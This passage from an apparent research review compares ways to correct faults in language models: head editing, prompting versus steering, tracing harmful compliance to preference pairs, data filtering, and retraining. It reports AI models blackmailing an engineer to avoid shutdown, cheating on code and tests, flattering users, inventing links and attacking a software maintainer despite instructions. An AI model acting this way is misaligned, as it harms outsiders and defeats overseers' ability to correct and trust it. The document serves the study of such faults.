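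Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits to 16 random heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing just one head was enough in five cases, and none of those five heads had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads may have looked special at first only because the same measurements had determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them.

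### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Developers also have to choose between changing the prompt, the weights and the network's internal activity. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all three on two small Gemma models. They used each method to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests, with 500 concepts per test. A language model gave every answer three marks from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so a zero for any of them makes the overall score zero.

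Wu and colleagues also scored most of the methods on how well they could detect a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best method | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Steering pattern trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
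| Average activity with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, pattern chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, pattern chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a simple formula trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best tools for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder patterns better suited to detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. A pattern can reliably accompany a concept without producing it, so overseers can't assume that a tool that detects a trait will also remove it.

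Prompting's lead also grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while LoRA's fell slightly. But prompting a model to add a harmless concept is easier than prompting it to suppress a trained habit, or to keep following the prompt when a user is trying to get round it. The ranking can also reverse, as in the character-training study, where a mathematical constitution worked in training but not as a prompt.

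Some of the weak results for autoencoders came from how Wu and colleagues picked the patterns. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the patterns with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. Knowing more about what a pattern does can therefore improve control, although LoRA had scored well below prompting.

### Tracing a fault to preference examples

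The case for changing the component that explains a behaviour is stronger when that component is a set of faulty training examples. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has traced several faults in open models to pairs of answers used in preference training. This training makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one. Goodfire used models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the individual pairs and checkpoints from before and after preference training.

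Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why preference training made OLMo 2 7B obey some harmful requests it had previously refused when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire measured how the network's internal activity differed between obeying and refusing, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched this pattern. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire retrained the model after each of three changes.

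| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Here the explanation was a good guide to what to change. Removing the pairs did no measurable harm to mathematics or instruction-following, and ranking them cost about $30 in computation, against $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read them. Yet the biggest improvement came from the crudest change, which used the ranking only to pick four source models. Swapping pairs also worked better than removing them, though it slightly reduced mathematics performance. A swapped pair teaches the model to refuse, so swapping removes the old influence and adds a new one. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's date experiment,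 replacing the suspect answers worked but deleting them did not.

Goodfire later tried to predict such faults before training. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), it ran about 260,000 pairs from Olmo 3's preference data through a model and compared the concepts active in the preferred and rejected answers. Its predictions of which behaviours would become more or less common had an R² of 0.9 against the actual changes. Many of the pairs that weakened the model's safeguards presented a harmful request as fiction. Training on corrected data kept the gains in general performance without the loss of safety.

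The method also found faults that nobody had thought to test for, including a new preference for stories in which a character's flatulence kills fish. The trained model also invented web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and it praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire traced both of these faults to clusters of examples but could only partly remove them.

### Four places to correct a fault in the data

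*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's predictions, compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait from its data.

| What the developer changes | How it works |
|---|---|
| Data | Remove examples, or parts of them, that carry the trait |
| Prompt during training | Ask for the trait, as in inoculation prompting |
| Internal activity during training | Steer towards the trait, so that the weights have less need to learn it |
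| Reward | Subtract a score for the trait |

The reward correction is easy to follow with the selection equation. Let s measure how strongly an output shows the trait, and replace the reward r with

r′ = r − λs.

If outputs with the trait earn g more reward on average and score d higher on s, subtracting λs from the reward changes the gap to g − λd. The gap is zero when λ = g/d, and the trait then stops spreading. For example, if g = 0.3 and d = 1.5, λ should be 0.2.

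Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods by planting traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and mentions of goblins in 5% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B. All four substantially reduced the traits, but filtering the data was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits. The data was therefore not the most dependable component to change, even though it was known to be the source of the fault. The comparison is a little unfair to filtering, because the filter removed individual tokens instead of whole examples. Deleting every planted example would presumably have worked, but a developer with a real fault doesn't have a list of the examples that caused it.

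### Removing the examples that seem responsible

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours that became more common. For each one, they ranked the examples by several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random.

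One of the behaviours was telling people that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained anything like this phrase, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did not make the model use it less. Removing all bold type from the training examples did not reduce the model's use of it either. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems also picked up several of the behaviours, including a liberal lean.

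Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat brings that character out. If so, an overseer could be right that fine-tuning explains why the habits appeared and still find no fine-tuning examples worth removing.

The attribution methods had some success. In one test, half of the examples contained risky financial advice, which made the model misbehave widely. A language model picked out nearly all of these examples, and removing the ones it picked cut the misbehaviour from 19% to zero. Filtering also reduced refusal of harmful requests, an exception among the seven behaviours. Goodfire's most successful corrections concerned refusal too, so they may be weak evidence of how well filtering works for flattery or political bias.

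### Training on reasons and not just on the test

In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. When Anthropic tried to stop this, it started from an explanation of the behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from other training. The third possibility was that safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction.

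Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a similar test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was acting less like the character Anthropic had trained. Reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, which counts against the other two explanations. Better safety data and stories about well-behaved AI helped too, but this is weaker evidence, because a change can correct a fault without addressing its cause, as changes to random heads did in Wang and Veitch's study.

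The explanation still left many possible corrections, and they differed enormously.

| Data for further fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of such reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | About 1% |

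The advice data resembled the tests least, needed only 1/28 as many tokens as the largest set of dilemmas, and gave the best results on a broader audit. Training on the dilemmas improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on that audit. This kind of correction can be worse than none, because it removes the symptom that would have alerted the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

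Anthropic also did not have to change the pretraining text that had supplied the bad expectations. It trained on additional documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should act, and on stories about admirable AI. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents describing different intended behaviour.

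### Rewarding good traits without diagnosing a fault

OpenAI got broad improvements without first explaining any particular fault. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

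Jagadeesh and colleagues report that, after this small change, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users (83%), with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and losses on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including some for deception and cheating on code.

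The new model was also better than the comparison model at resisting prompts designed to make it misbehave, and it still responded to helpful instructions. It held up better under harmful fine-tuning too, but OpenAI made that comparison with a model that had gone through no reinforcement learning at all, so the beneficial traits may not be the reason. The experiments changed the conversations and the reward together, so they support this kind of training as an intervention but don't show whether the data or the reward signal contributed more.

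Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about training of this kind. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a model can improve on most tests and still behave badly in situations they don't cover. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer that July. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in flawed training environments, which Anthropic now partly blames for such incidents.

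Developers should therefore trust reach less than any other criterion until they have tested it. They should test a correction in situations unlike the ones that prompted it, and an explanation of the fault can help them choose those situations. For example, if a model falls back on pretraining wherever safety training left a gap, the developer should look for other gaps.

### When a prompt patch is enough

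Knowing what causes a behaviour is most useful for controlling it when the cause is concentrated in something the developer can change and nothing else in the system would produce the same behaviour without it. The mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2 came close to meeting these conditions. An explanation is less useful for control when many parts of the network could produce the behaviour, or when the behaviour belongs to a character that almost any training brings out. Even then, a developer who plans to train another model needs the explanation.

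A prompt patch can still be the right first step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault occurs 100 times a day. A patch available today stops 90% of cases in the products that account for 80% of use, which leaves 28 a day. Retraining would reduce the total to five a day across all products, but it takes 30 days.

| Plan | Faults over 180 days |
|---|---|
| Patch only | 5,040 |
| Retrain only | 3,750 |
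| Patch until the retrained model is ready | 1,590 |

Applying the patch and retraining the model is best if the company can afford to retrain. If it can do only one, the patch is better for a model it will replace within about four months, and retraining is better for one it will use longer.

A patch to the prompt is enough when the fault does little harm, the developer controls the prompt wherever the model runs, and the model follows the instruction reliably. OpenAI's instruction about goblins in Codex roughly met these conditions, and the company could let users remove it because nothing serious depended on it. An open-weight model fails the second condition, since anyone who downloads it can write a new prompt. Mythos 5 failed the third when it continued its attack in three of 25 simulated runs despite an instruction not to. A 12% failure rate would be tolerable for the goblin instruction,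 but a model that attacks outsiders at that rate needs different training or should not have access to them.
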